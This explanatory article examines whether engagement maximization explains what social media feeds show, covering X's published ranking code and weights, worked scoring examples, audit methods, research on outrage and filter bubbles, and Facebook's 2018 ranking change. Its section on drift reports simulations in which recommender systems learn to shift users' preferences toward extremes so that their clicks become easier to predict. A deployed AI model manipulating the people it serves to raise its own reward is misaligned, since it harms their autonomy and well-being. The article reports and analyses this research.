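# "The algorithm maximizes engagement": how well it explains what social media feeds do

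## How social media feeds are ranked, and how they are audited

A social media feed is the list of posts an app shows when someone opens it. Twitter and Instagram began with chronological feeds, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Facebook, Instagram, X (Twitter until July 2023), YouTube and TikTok now use ranking systems to choose and order most of what their users see. Engineers train these systems to predict engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. When a feed is full of angry or partisan posts, or users find it hard to stop scrolling, critics and many researchers explain this by saying that the algorithm maximizes engagement.

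"The algorithm maximizes engagement" explains a feed by its objective, the quantity that engineers build or tune a system to make as large as possible. This kind of explanation predicts what the system does from that quantity, without tracing its inner workings. For example, anyone who knows that a chess program is built to win can predict, without reading its code, that it will capture an undefended queen. How well this works for feeds depends on what exactly the ranking system maximizes and how much of the feed comes from somewhere else.

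### From candidate posts to a feed

X is the natural example because it is the only major network that has published parts of its recommendation code. In a 2023 announcement quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, the company said that users posted roughly 500 million tweets a day. No model can score all of them every time a user refreshes the feed, so ranking begins with a search for candidate posts. The posts available to a user at a given moment are called that user's inventory.

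According to the description that X published with its code in January 2026, a program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches posts by everyone else. Phoenix uses one neural network to turn the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, and a second to turn each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Past engagement therefore shapes the feed before ranking starts, because it affects which strangers' posts get ranked.

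X then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts or with muted words. The remaining posts go to a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. For each post, the transformer estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. Eleven show interest: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering on the post, and following the author. The other four reject the post or its author: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post.

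The model scores each candidate post independently of the others. X chose this design so that a post's score doesn't change with the rest of the batch and can be stored and reused. As a result, ten near-identical posts can all score highly, and only a later step can thin them out.

### The score

X combines the predictions with a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

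Ranking systems multiply the prediction for each action by a number called a weight. Facebook and Twitter have both used such weights. For Twitter's 2023 system, Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12.0 for a click through to a profile. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply that the post's author then answers counts as much as 75 retweets.

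This example uses two invented posts. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, which many people like and few discuss. Post B is a stranger's complaint about a new tax. In this example, the model's predictions for one user are as follows, with all other actions left out.

| | Post A (photo) | Post B (complaint) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a retweet | 0.02 | 0.02 |
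| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score with the 2023 reply weight, 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.585 |
| Score with a reply weight of 1 | 0.130 | 0.085 |

With the published weights, the complaint scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.585 and ranks well above the photo. If the reply weight is cut to 1, the photo ranks first. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.5. The user, posts and predictions are the same in both cases, and each ordering maximizes engagement as defined by its weights, which someone has to choose.

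The formula also gives heavy weight to negative reactions. PostEverywhere, which sells posting software and copies its figures from Twitter's documentation, lists 2023 weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. If the model also predicts a 0.5 percent chance that the user will hide post B or mute its author, the post loses 0.37 and its score falls to 0.215, below the photo's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. It found no sign that the 2023 formula used the time a user lingers on a post. X had added lingering to its list of predictions by January 2026.

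These weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done. People online misread them in August 2026, when X published a weight of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer traced the August code with the help of an AI tool, explains the error. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large for such a small probability to noticeably affect the total.

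### Rules that staff add

Besides the weighted sum, the feed depends on hand-set rules, which are boosts, demotions or filters that staff add to the ranking and that the system does not learn from engagement data. In its January 2026 description, X claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". "Feature" here means an input to the model, and in that sense the claim may well be right. But the same document lists a step that lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and another that adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

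*A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the numbers for August 2026. An author's first post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 percent, and the one after that 43.75 percent, down to a floor of 25 percent. X multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. For original posts by people who follow the user back, it raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. In the example above, the August weights for likes, reposts and replies alone would give the photo 0.17 and the complaint 0.245. The discount for unfollowed accounts lowers the complaint to about 0.18, which still puts it slightly ahead. If the friend and the user follow each other, the hand-written rule for mutual follows raises the photo's score to 0.32, and the photo ranks first.

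Scoring leaves 50 posts, of which 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 can replace posts removed by the final visibility checks. Those checks can drop a post or put it behind a warning, and 26 of them apply only when the user does not follow the author. In X's 2023 repository, *the algorithm*, engineers described the purpose of the visibility filters as legal compliance, product quality, user trust and the protection of revenue. The August 2026 code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which nobody could have deduced from the objective.

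### What X has published and what it has kept back

Twitter first released code in spring 2023. The release included the structure of the system and, in a separate document, the weights. The company held back the training data and the trained model, citing safety and privacy. Musk promised to keep the code up to date, but according to Social Media Today, X did not.

X released new source code for its algorithm on 20 January 2026, and Musk pledged to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The release shows the pipeline described above, the 15 predicted actions and whether their weights are positive (likes, reposts and shares) or negative (blocks, mutes and reports). It omits the weights' values, which is a serious gap because the worked example shows that changing one weight can reverse a ranking. It also omits the live trained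 model, which holds most of what the system has learned about users. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that the release helped anyone trying to understand how X works. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, added that Grok's role in prioritizing posts remained unclear.

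Later releases filled some of the gaps. In May 2026, X (2026) added a small pre-trained version of Phoenix, with two transformer layers, so that outsiders could run the whole sequence. On 13 August, X released the weights used to score user actions. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, against −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Before publication, X gave the code to outside researchers, who trained and ran the scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).

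X still keeps private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, arguing that spammers would exploit them. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders can run the ranker and the score themselves. Doing so shows how the published program handles a given input, but it cannot prove that X's servers run the same program with the same settings. It therefore cannot settle old accusations, such as that Musk's own account gets special treatment.

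The weights also go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's unofficial reading of a release in late 2026, Peter Mick reports that the "not interested" weight changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and puts the like weight at 0.708. The penalty shrank relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79, because the like weight rose faster, although Mick presents the penalty as harsher. Any statement about what X's ranking favours needs a date, as does any statement about platforms that publish nothing.

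### Two levels of optimization

Employees at Twitter and other platforms choose the weights, which the discussion so far has taken as given. Choosing them is a second round of optimization with its own objective.

At the lower level, engineers train the model to predict accurately. The feed then sorts posts by score, so those with the highest expected engagement, as weighted by the formula, come first. At the upper level, staff try different weights, rules and models and keep the versions that do best on the measures the company cares about. They do this largely through A/B tests, in which the company gives a random group of users the new version, leaves a comparable group on the old one, and compares the two after some days or weeks on measures such as time spent, days active or the share of users who return. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come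 from the change.

In a 2019 post on the blog of the software library TensorFlow, Twitter defended ranking by its overall effects on users. The company wrote that its metrics and surveys showed users were more satisfied when they saw the best tweets first, and that ranking made people converse more and come back more often. This is the company's own account of its motives, and satisfaction, conversation and return visits don't necessarily rise or fall together.

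"The algorithm maximizes engagement" can refer to either level, and the two can give opposite predictions. Suppose a post provokes many replies, but people who see a lot of such posts gradually stop opening the app. The lower level favours the post. The upper level favours a smaller reply weight if the tests run long enough to catch the departures. If the tests last two weeks and the departures take six months, the upper level favours the post as well, and the company harms its own goal without noticing. X's reply weight fell from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in August 2026. An outsider cannot tell from these two numbers alone whether staff learned that replies drive people away or just rescaled the formula for a new model.

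A/B tests also compare only the versions that somebody thought to try. Managers may overrule the results to satisfy advertisers, the law or the owner's taste. An explanation at the upper level therefore describes what a company does, including the exceptions it makes.

### Four ways to test a feed

An audit is an internal or external test of what a ranking system shows people. Researchers use four main designs, and much of the disagreement about feeds comes from treating results from one design as if they came from another.

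Some researchers recruit real users and collect paired feeds, for example with a browser extension that records the ranked posts each volunteer sees and the posts a chronological feed would have shown at the same moment. Because both feeds belong to the same person, differences between people do not affect the comparison. This gives a realistic picture of what ranking adds and removes for those users, but it does not measure how the posts affect their opinions. People who agree to install a research extension may also differ from those who refuse.

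Some audits use automated accounts instead of volunteers. The researcher writes programs that follow chosen accounts, watch chosen videos for chosen lengths of time, and log every recommendation. Two accounts can be identical except for one habit, which isolates the system's response to that habit more precisely than any study of real users can. But the programs behave less realistically than people do. One that watches every recommended video to the end, or never hits "not interested", gets a feed that few people would see. These audits show what the system can recommend to an account with a given history, but not how many people have such a history.

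Researchers can measure the effects of a ranked feed by randomly assigning some users to a chronological feed and others to the ranked one, with or without the platform's help, and surveying both groups some weeks later. Differences in attitudes or time spent can then be attributed to the feed. But everyone else on the platform still uses the ranked feed, and authors still write for it, so the experiment measures what happens when a few people switch, not what would happen if the whole platform did. It also doesn't measure effects that take years.

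The company's own experiments use the same logic, with far more people and direct access to the ranking system. Staff can change a single weight and hold everything else fixed, which comes closest to testing the role of the objective itself. Outsiders learn of the results when the company publishes them or an employee leaks them, so the results they see are not a fair sample. The experiments also usually measure what the company wanted to know for its own decisions.

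### Baselines, amplification and effect sizes

Most audits compare the ranked feed with the chronological one. Amplification is how often people see a kind of post under ranking, relative to a stated baseline. Suppose politicians write 600 of every 10,000 posts that users see in the ranked feed and 400 of every 10,000 in the chronological feed. Amplification is then 600/400 = 1.5, an increase of 50 percent. But if politicians wrote 800 of every 10,000 posts in the inventory from which the ranker chose, amplification against that baseline is 600/800 = 0.75, a decrease of 25 percent. Both figures are correct, so a claim of amplification has no definite meaning without a stated baseline.

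The chronological feed is a convenient baseline because users know it and platforms can supply it, but it is not neutral, since it favours people who post a lot. If a user follows 100 accounts, and one posts 50 times a day while the rest post once, a third of the feed comes from that one account. Ranking also affects which accounts users follow, since they found some of those accounts through earlier recommendations.

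X's For You feed includes posts from accounts users don't follow, while its chronological feed does not. Switching between them changes where the posts come from and how they are ordered. It also changes the moderation rules, because X applies extra visibility checks to posts from accounts users don't follow. Any measured difference between the feeds combines the effects of all three changes. To attribute it to the ranking objective, a researcher has to show that the weighted predictions produced it, rather than the supply of posts or a hand-set rule.

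Studies usually report effects on people in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely values spread around their average. Suppose four users rate their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100 and answer 10, 10, 50 and 50. The average is 30 and every answer is 20 points from it, so the SD is 20. When the distances differ, the SD is the square root of the average squared distance. If a different feed raises the average rating by 2 points, the effect is 2/20 = 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the original distribution to about the 54th. If the SD were 10, the same 2-point increase would be an effect of 0.2 SD.

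Smaller effects take many more people to detect. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a researcher who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations needs about 1,600 people in each group. For an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, the number is about 157,000. Nearly all university teams are unable to run a study that large, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can do so routinely. When an outside experiment finds no effect, the first thing to check is how small an effect it could have detected.

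## What "it maximizes engagement" predicts, and the assumptions each prediction needs

An observer can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen because the observer knows its objective and the rules of chess, and has seen from past games that it plays well. The rules determine which moves are possible and why capturing a queen helps. Someone who knew only that a machine was built to win an unfamiliar game could not predict its moves.

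A feed's contents depend on the available posts and on how people tend to react to them. The ranking formula favours posts that get reactions, but which posts get reactions can vary between groups of users, topics and weeks. Any prediction about what a feed will contain therefore needs an assumption about users' behaviour, and that assumption can be false even if the system does maximize engagement.

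People commonly draw five predictions from the objective. The table sets each beside what it needs in addition.

| Prediction | What it needs besides the objective |
|---|---|
| Ranked feeds draw more engagement than chronological ones | The model predicts reactions better than a post's age does |
| They show more angry posts and more out-group animosity (hostility toward the other political side) | People who see such posts react to them more, in ways that the weights reward |
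| They show more of what users already agree with | People react more to posts they agree with |
| Over time, they draw users toward more extreme material and views | Posts change people, and the changed people engage more |
| Any other order of the same posts lowers engagement | The predictions are accurate and nothing keeps the system from finding the best order |

### More engagement than the newest posts would get

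The claim that ranking raises engagement comes closest to following from the objective alone. Suppose six posts are waiting and a user will see three. From newest to oldest, the true probabilities of a like are 8, 6, 7, 2, 9 and 4 percent. The newest three posts get 0.21 likes on average. A ranker that uses these probabilities picks the posts with 9, 8 and 7 percent and gets 0.24. A ranker whose predictions are random gets 0.18 on average, which is worse than showing the newest three.

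With the data that platforms hold, it should not be hard for a ranked feed to get more engagement than a chronological one. If it failed to, that would badly damage the explanation, but success would be only weak support, because a system built to show people what they are glad to have seen would probably raise engagement too.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when engagement and benefit come apart. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe nothing except how long they stay. After each item, there is a probability *p* that impulse carries the user on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness", after snacks that make people reach for one more. When impulse does not take over, the user stops to consider whether to leave. On reflection, each item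 is worth *v* to the user on average until the user has had enough, and after each item the probability of still wanting more is *q*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Two equations follow:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both equations, the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user then consumes on impulse. Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. With *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, the results are as follows.

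| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | none: the user stays away | 0 |

If a platform raises *p* step by step, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 15, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is always highest at the level where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the platform had instead raised *q* from 0.9 to about 0.91, sessions would also have grown, to 11 items, but the user's benefit would have risen to 5.5. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge.

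In the model, users leave suddenly only if they correctly judge what a visit is worth. Those who overestimate it would keep coming back even though visits left them worse off, and the platform would get no warning. In either case, a longer session under ranking does not show whether the user gained from it.

### Hostile posts and the reactions they get

The best-known evidence that moral anger spreads comes from a 2017 study by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues of tweets on contentious topics. They counted words that express both a moral judgment and an emotion. Each such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, according to the summary in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. If the effect compounds, three such words would be associated with about 73 percent more retweets.

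Brady's explanation, the motivation–attention–design model, combines three causes. People want to share moral and emotional posts because sharing them affirms their membership of a group. Such posts also stand out, which captures attention. Platform features such as likes and ranking algorithms then amplify both of these existing biases.

Later tests of the 2017 result have been mixed. In 2021, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested it on other collections of tweets. The count of moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a new replication and a pooled analysis in which the association held but was smaller.

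Hostility toward political opponents looks like a stronger predictor. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the other side were substantially more likely to be shared, and that this effect was much larger than that of emotional language. But the pattern varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the main predictor of engagement for both Republicans and Democrats, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive immediately after each party's leadership came under threat. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* had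 earlier looked for such changes outside the United States by comparing the six months before and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Not every negative emotion helps a post. *Immigrant-critical alternative media in online conversations* cites work by Berger and Milkman in which exciting emotions, pleasant or unpleasant, increased sharing, while sadness could reduce it. If they are right, an engagement ranker should promote posts that evoke delight or outrage and demote posts that evoke sadness.

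Most of this evidence has a weakness when used to explain feeds. Researchers usually count shares on platforms that already rank posts, and a post's share count depends on how many people saw it. Suppose 10,000 people see a calm post and 1 percent share it, while 20,000 see a hostile post and 0.6 percent share it. The hostile post gets 120 shares to the calm one's 100, although each viewer was less likely to share it. The ranker predicts what each viewer will do, so it should rank the calm post higher. Citing the share counts to explain why the ranker favoured hostility would mean using the ranker's own output as evidence.

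Removing hostile posts and measuring the effect avoids this problem. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) cites work by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who found that curbing toxic content reduced engagement, which supports the premise that hostility holds people's attention. The prediction also depends on the weights, because hostile posts may provoke the hides and blocks that X's formula penalizes.

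### Posts that users already agree with

Eli Pariser, an American activist, raised the opposite worry in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser is on the political left but had deliberately befriended conservatives on Facebook, and one day he noticed that their posts had disappeared from his feed. He had been clicking more often on links from his liberal friends, and Facebook had used those clicks to judge what he wanted. Pariser argues that each click narrows what a person sees next, until the feed shows mostly what the person already believes. He calls this a filter bubble, and says that users do not choose to enter it and cannot see what the system has left out.

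The argument works only if people prefer to engage with what they agree with, which seems to be true of sharing. Germano and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri and colleagues in which liberals shared left-leaning articles about three times as often as moderate ones and almost never shared right-leaning ones, while conservatives did the reverse.

Replies may follow a different pattern, because people also reply to argue. Suppose a user sees one post that praises her party and another in which an opponent attacks it. She has a 10 percent chance of liking the praise and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. She has a 1 percent chance of liking the attack and a 3 percent chance of replying to it. With X's August 2026 weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the praise scores 0.10 and the attack 0.155, so she sees more of what she opposes. If a reply counted at most twice as much as a like,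 the praise would score higher and she would see more of what she agrees with. Both feeds maximize engagement, but the one using X's weights contradicts the filter bubble.

The predictions of more hostility and more agreement can still both come true. A user may agree with a post in which her own side attacks the other party, and share it because it is hostile. Her feed then contains more out-group animosity and fewer opposing voices. An audit can distinguish this case from others only if it records both who wrote a post and whom it attacks. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* notes in its review of earlier work that people favour content that matches their views, but that opposition to the other side may have an even larger effect.

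The objective is also neutral between parties, since swapping the labels "left" and "right" throughout the formula would not change the scores. If a ranked feed helps one party, either the parties' supporters or posts differ in some way that affects engagement, or the cause lies outside the objective, such as a hand-set rule. Predicting that engagement ranking helps the right therefore requires an assumption about how people respond to the right's posts.

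### A model in which the same objective has opposite effects

Germano and colleagues show how much the predictions depend on who reacts. In their model, people want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private impression of it, and each news item carries a signal about it. Before clicking, people can see which side an item is on, but not how extreme it is. Most prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

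After clicking, some people "highlight" the item, which stands for liking or sharing it. They do so only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views are more likely to highlight than moderates are. The platform then ranks items by popularity, counting 1 for a click and adding a weight, η, for a highlight. Higher-ranked items get more clicks, which raises their popularity again. In the long run, the clicks on items at a given position between the extremes are proportional to

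(1 + η × highlights per click at that position) × (number of items at that position).

Suppose 1 in 20 clicks on a moderate item leads to a highlight, compared with 1 in 4 clicks on an extreme item. If η is 0, the two items get equal traffic. If η is 10, the moderate item's factor is 1.5 and the extreme item's is 3.5, so the extreme item gets more than twice as many clicks. In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased engagement, but it also increased the model's index of polarization from 1.8 to 2.8 and its index of misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6. The platform in this model has no information about which items are extreme.

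Germano and colleagues then changed one assumption, letting moderates highlight as readily as everyone else. Moderates are more numerous, so items near the centre now collected the most highlights. Raising η still increased engagement, but polarization fell from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7. They suggest that the original assumption fits political news and the new one fits sport or entertainment. They cite a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of political and world news were concentrated at both ideological extremes but shares of softer news were not.

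Personalization had a separate effect in the model. Giving each side a ranking based mainly on its own members' clicks and highlights increased engagement and polarization in both cases but barely changed misinformation. This supports Pariser if, as the model assumes, most people prefer their own side.

The misinformation result also assumes that people's first impressions scatter evenly around the right answer. This puts the truth in the middle of opinion, so an extreme item is automatically less accurate. On a question where most people are wrong, the same mechanism could promote a correct minority view. The main model also treats left and right symmetrically, so extreme items on both sides gain equally. The paper then looks for such effects in survey data from around Facebook's 2018 change of ranking weights.

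### Drift toward the extreme

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known argument for long-run drift in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A system that maximizes clicks can learn what people like to click on, but it can also get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell proposed that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If he is right, a system that could move its users toward the extremes would get more clicks by doing so, even if nobody intended it.

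*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) ties Russell's concern to reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward, including later reward. What the program recommends depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a user clicks on mixed news 30 percent of the time and on extreme news 20 percent, but ten days of only extreme news would raise the second figure to 60 percent. A system that optimizes only for the next click always shows mixed news. With one recommendation a day for 100 days, mixed news yields an expected 30 clicks. Extreme news yields 56, with 2 in the first ten days and 54 in the remaining ninety, so a system that plans over all 100 days shows extreme news from the start. If it plans over 13 days or fewer, it shows mixed news.

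Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated political recommendations using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched their new views more successful.

A system that looks only one click ahead can change people by accident. If a user already clicks slightly more often on extreme news, the system shows it every day, and that exposure shifts the user's preferences further. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of system with reinforcement learning on the same simulated users. Both drove users' preferences toward a single point, but reinforcement learning did so more. The paper used the way preferences drifted under random recommendations as its baseline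 for "safe" changes. On a measure of how far each system departed from that baseline, reinforcement learning did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted system, which did 40 percent worse than a system trained with a penalty for changing its users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a recommender that looks only one step ahead can still learn to change users' interests. They simulated a news service on which users grew more interested in whatever topic the system put first, and returned more often if they liked it. The recommender was a simple click predictor. In half of the runs, the researchers trained 20 copies and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Under this selection, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests also changed faster and further. Some copies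 were more accurate because their users had become easier to predict. Only learners with accuracy above 60 percent showed the extra change.

X's published ranker does not plan ahead, so Russell's argument does not apply to it directly. But staff who keep whichever version wins an A/B test are also selecting among learners by results. If a version gains partly by changing its users during the test, that gain counts in its favor. The comparison is loose, because a company tests far fewer versions than Krueger's team did and its staff can reject a winner.

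In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change, so the experiments show that a system can exploit changeable users but not how changeable real people are. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. By then, YouTube and Meta had both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the planning that Russell's argument requires was more than hypothetical.

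### Every other order does worse

Taken literally, "maximizes" means that any reordering of the feed lowers engagement. This is the boldest of the five predictions, since a single reordering that reliably raises engagement would refute it. A chronological feed is a weak test because it is only one alternative, and usually a bad one. Researchers can test the prediction better by taking the posts a platform was about to show and moving some, such as the hostile ones, further down.

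Real systems may fall short of maximum engagement. The fifth post on one subject is probably less welcome than the first, and a ranker like X's, which scores posts separately, cannot account for this. Hand-set rules can move the feed closer to the most engaging order or further from it.

If two posts score 0.200 and 0.199, swapping them loses almost no engagement, and a feed may contain thousands of such near-ties. If an experiment moves hostile posts down and finds no drop in engagement, the feed may not have been at its maximum, or many different feeds may come close to that maximum. In the second case, a platform could show far less hostility and lose little engagement, so the goal of maximizing engagement would not explain why it shows as much as it does.

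### "It must have been engaging"

The claim that a feed maximizes engagement is circular when the only evidence that a post was engaging is that the system showed it. Used this way, the claim can fit any result, so it doesn't predict which one will occur. If an audit finds more anger in a ranked feed, someone can say that anger engages people, and they can say the same about cat videos if it finds more of those. If it finds more moderate politics, they can say that users were tired of fighting.

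The two levels of optimization give defenders of the claim another way to defend it against contrary evidence. If a feed gets fewer clicks this month, they can say that the company is maximizing visits over the year. If visits fall as well, they can say that the tests may have been too short for staff to notice the drop.

Saying that a chess program tries to win can predict its moves because the rules define winning in advance, and anyone can work out the best move without watching the program. Predictions about a feed also have to be made independently of what the feed shows. Researchers have to decide beforehand which actions count as engagement, how to weight them, and over what period. They then have to measure how often people react to each kind of post per view, preferably when the order is random, so that the ranker has not already chosen the audience. From those rates and the posts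 available, they can calculate what an engagement-maximizing feed would show and compare the real feed with it. Alternatively, someone can change the objective while keeping the posts and users the same, and check whether the feed changes in the predicted direction.

Even then, knowing the objective may not be enough. In Krueger's experiments, changing only the training method completely changed the learners' behaviour, although the measure of success stayed the same. Two platforms with identical weights and users could show different things because their systems learned in different ways or from different histories.

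## Facebook's 2018 change of ranking weights and the angry reaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed the objective of its feed. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents that recorded the new weights, the staff's doubts about them and the results of later corrections. Outsiders can use these documents to compare how the feed behaved under several definitions of engagement, as far as Facebook's staff measured it.

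### The announcement and the second motive

On 11 January, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. According to Fortune (2018), the feed would favour what friends and family shared over posts from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

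Facebook already ranked posts by engagement before the 2018 update. In a post explaining the update, Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote that the number of people who reacted to, commented on or shared a post helped determine how high it appeared. The update added a prediction of which posts a user would want to discuss with friends. Axios reported that the company would also measure success by engagement such as comments instead of time spent. So Facebook was replacing one kind of engagement with another as its target.

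Fortune (2018) reported on 31 January that time spent on Facebook had fallen by roughly 5 percent, but so soon after the announcement, the drop probably also reflects earlier changes to the feed.

In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used the leaked documents to identify a less public motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never fully worked out the reason for the decline, but concluded that the spread of professionally made content, especially video, was probably part of it. In a training video, one employee justified the change by citing both an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

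### Thirty points for a comment

Under the new system, a like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. According to Germano and colleagues, the multiplier was between 0.3 and 0.5 for people with only an indirect link, such as those who were not friends. A stranger's significant comment was therefore worth 9 to 15 points, compared with one for a friend's like.

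Posts by newspapers, politicians and other public pages earned points mainly through what staff called "downstream MSI". In a leaked document that Germano and colleagues quote, staff explained that a post by the New York Times or Donald Trump earned points for the chance that a user would reshare it and that friends would then react, comment or reshare it again, not for the user's own like.

In an invented example, a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a newspaper's calm report and a 0.5 percent chance of resharing it. The user has a 2 percent chance of liking an angry commentary and a 2 percent chance of resharing it. If each reshare brings 35 points of activity from friends, the report's expected score from reshares is 0.005 × 35 = 0.175 points and the commentary's is 0.02 × 35 = 0.7. The commentary's score is four times as high, although the user is ten times as likely to like the report.

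By Facebook's own measures, the change succeeded. Hagey and Horwitz reported that in tests run in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

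### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading most. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals spread less. Under the new ranking weights, a comment attacking the list could raise its ranking as much as one praising it.

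Peretti had a commercial interest in blaming the ranking. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 percent in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore. But Breitbart, a right-wing site that thrives on partisan conflict, lost 46 percent, so not all divisive publishers gained. These figures count visits to the sites, not views on Facebook, where a post can spread without anyone opening the link.

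Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. In their April 2019 report, a Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the shift to the change in ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India said much the same, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

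Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the estimate from Poland comes from one team describing itself. Outside evidence from Spain is no stronger. The firm Constella Intelligence found 43 percent more insults and threats on public political pages in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but that period began before the ranking change, and the clashes could explain the rise. Even so, the complaints suggest an effect that the worked example leaves out. When authors learn what the weights reward, they write more of it, so the inventory changes along with the ranking.

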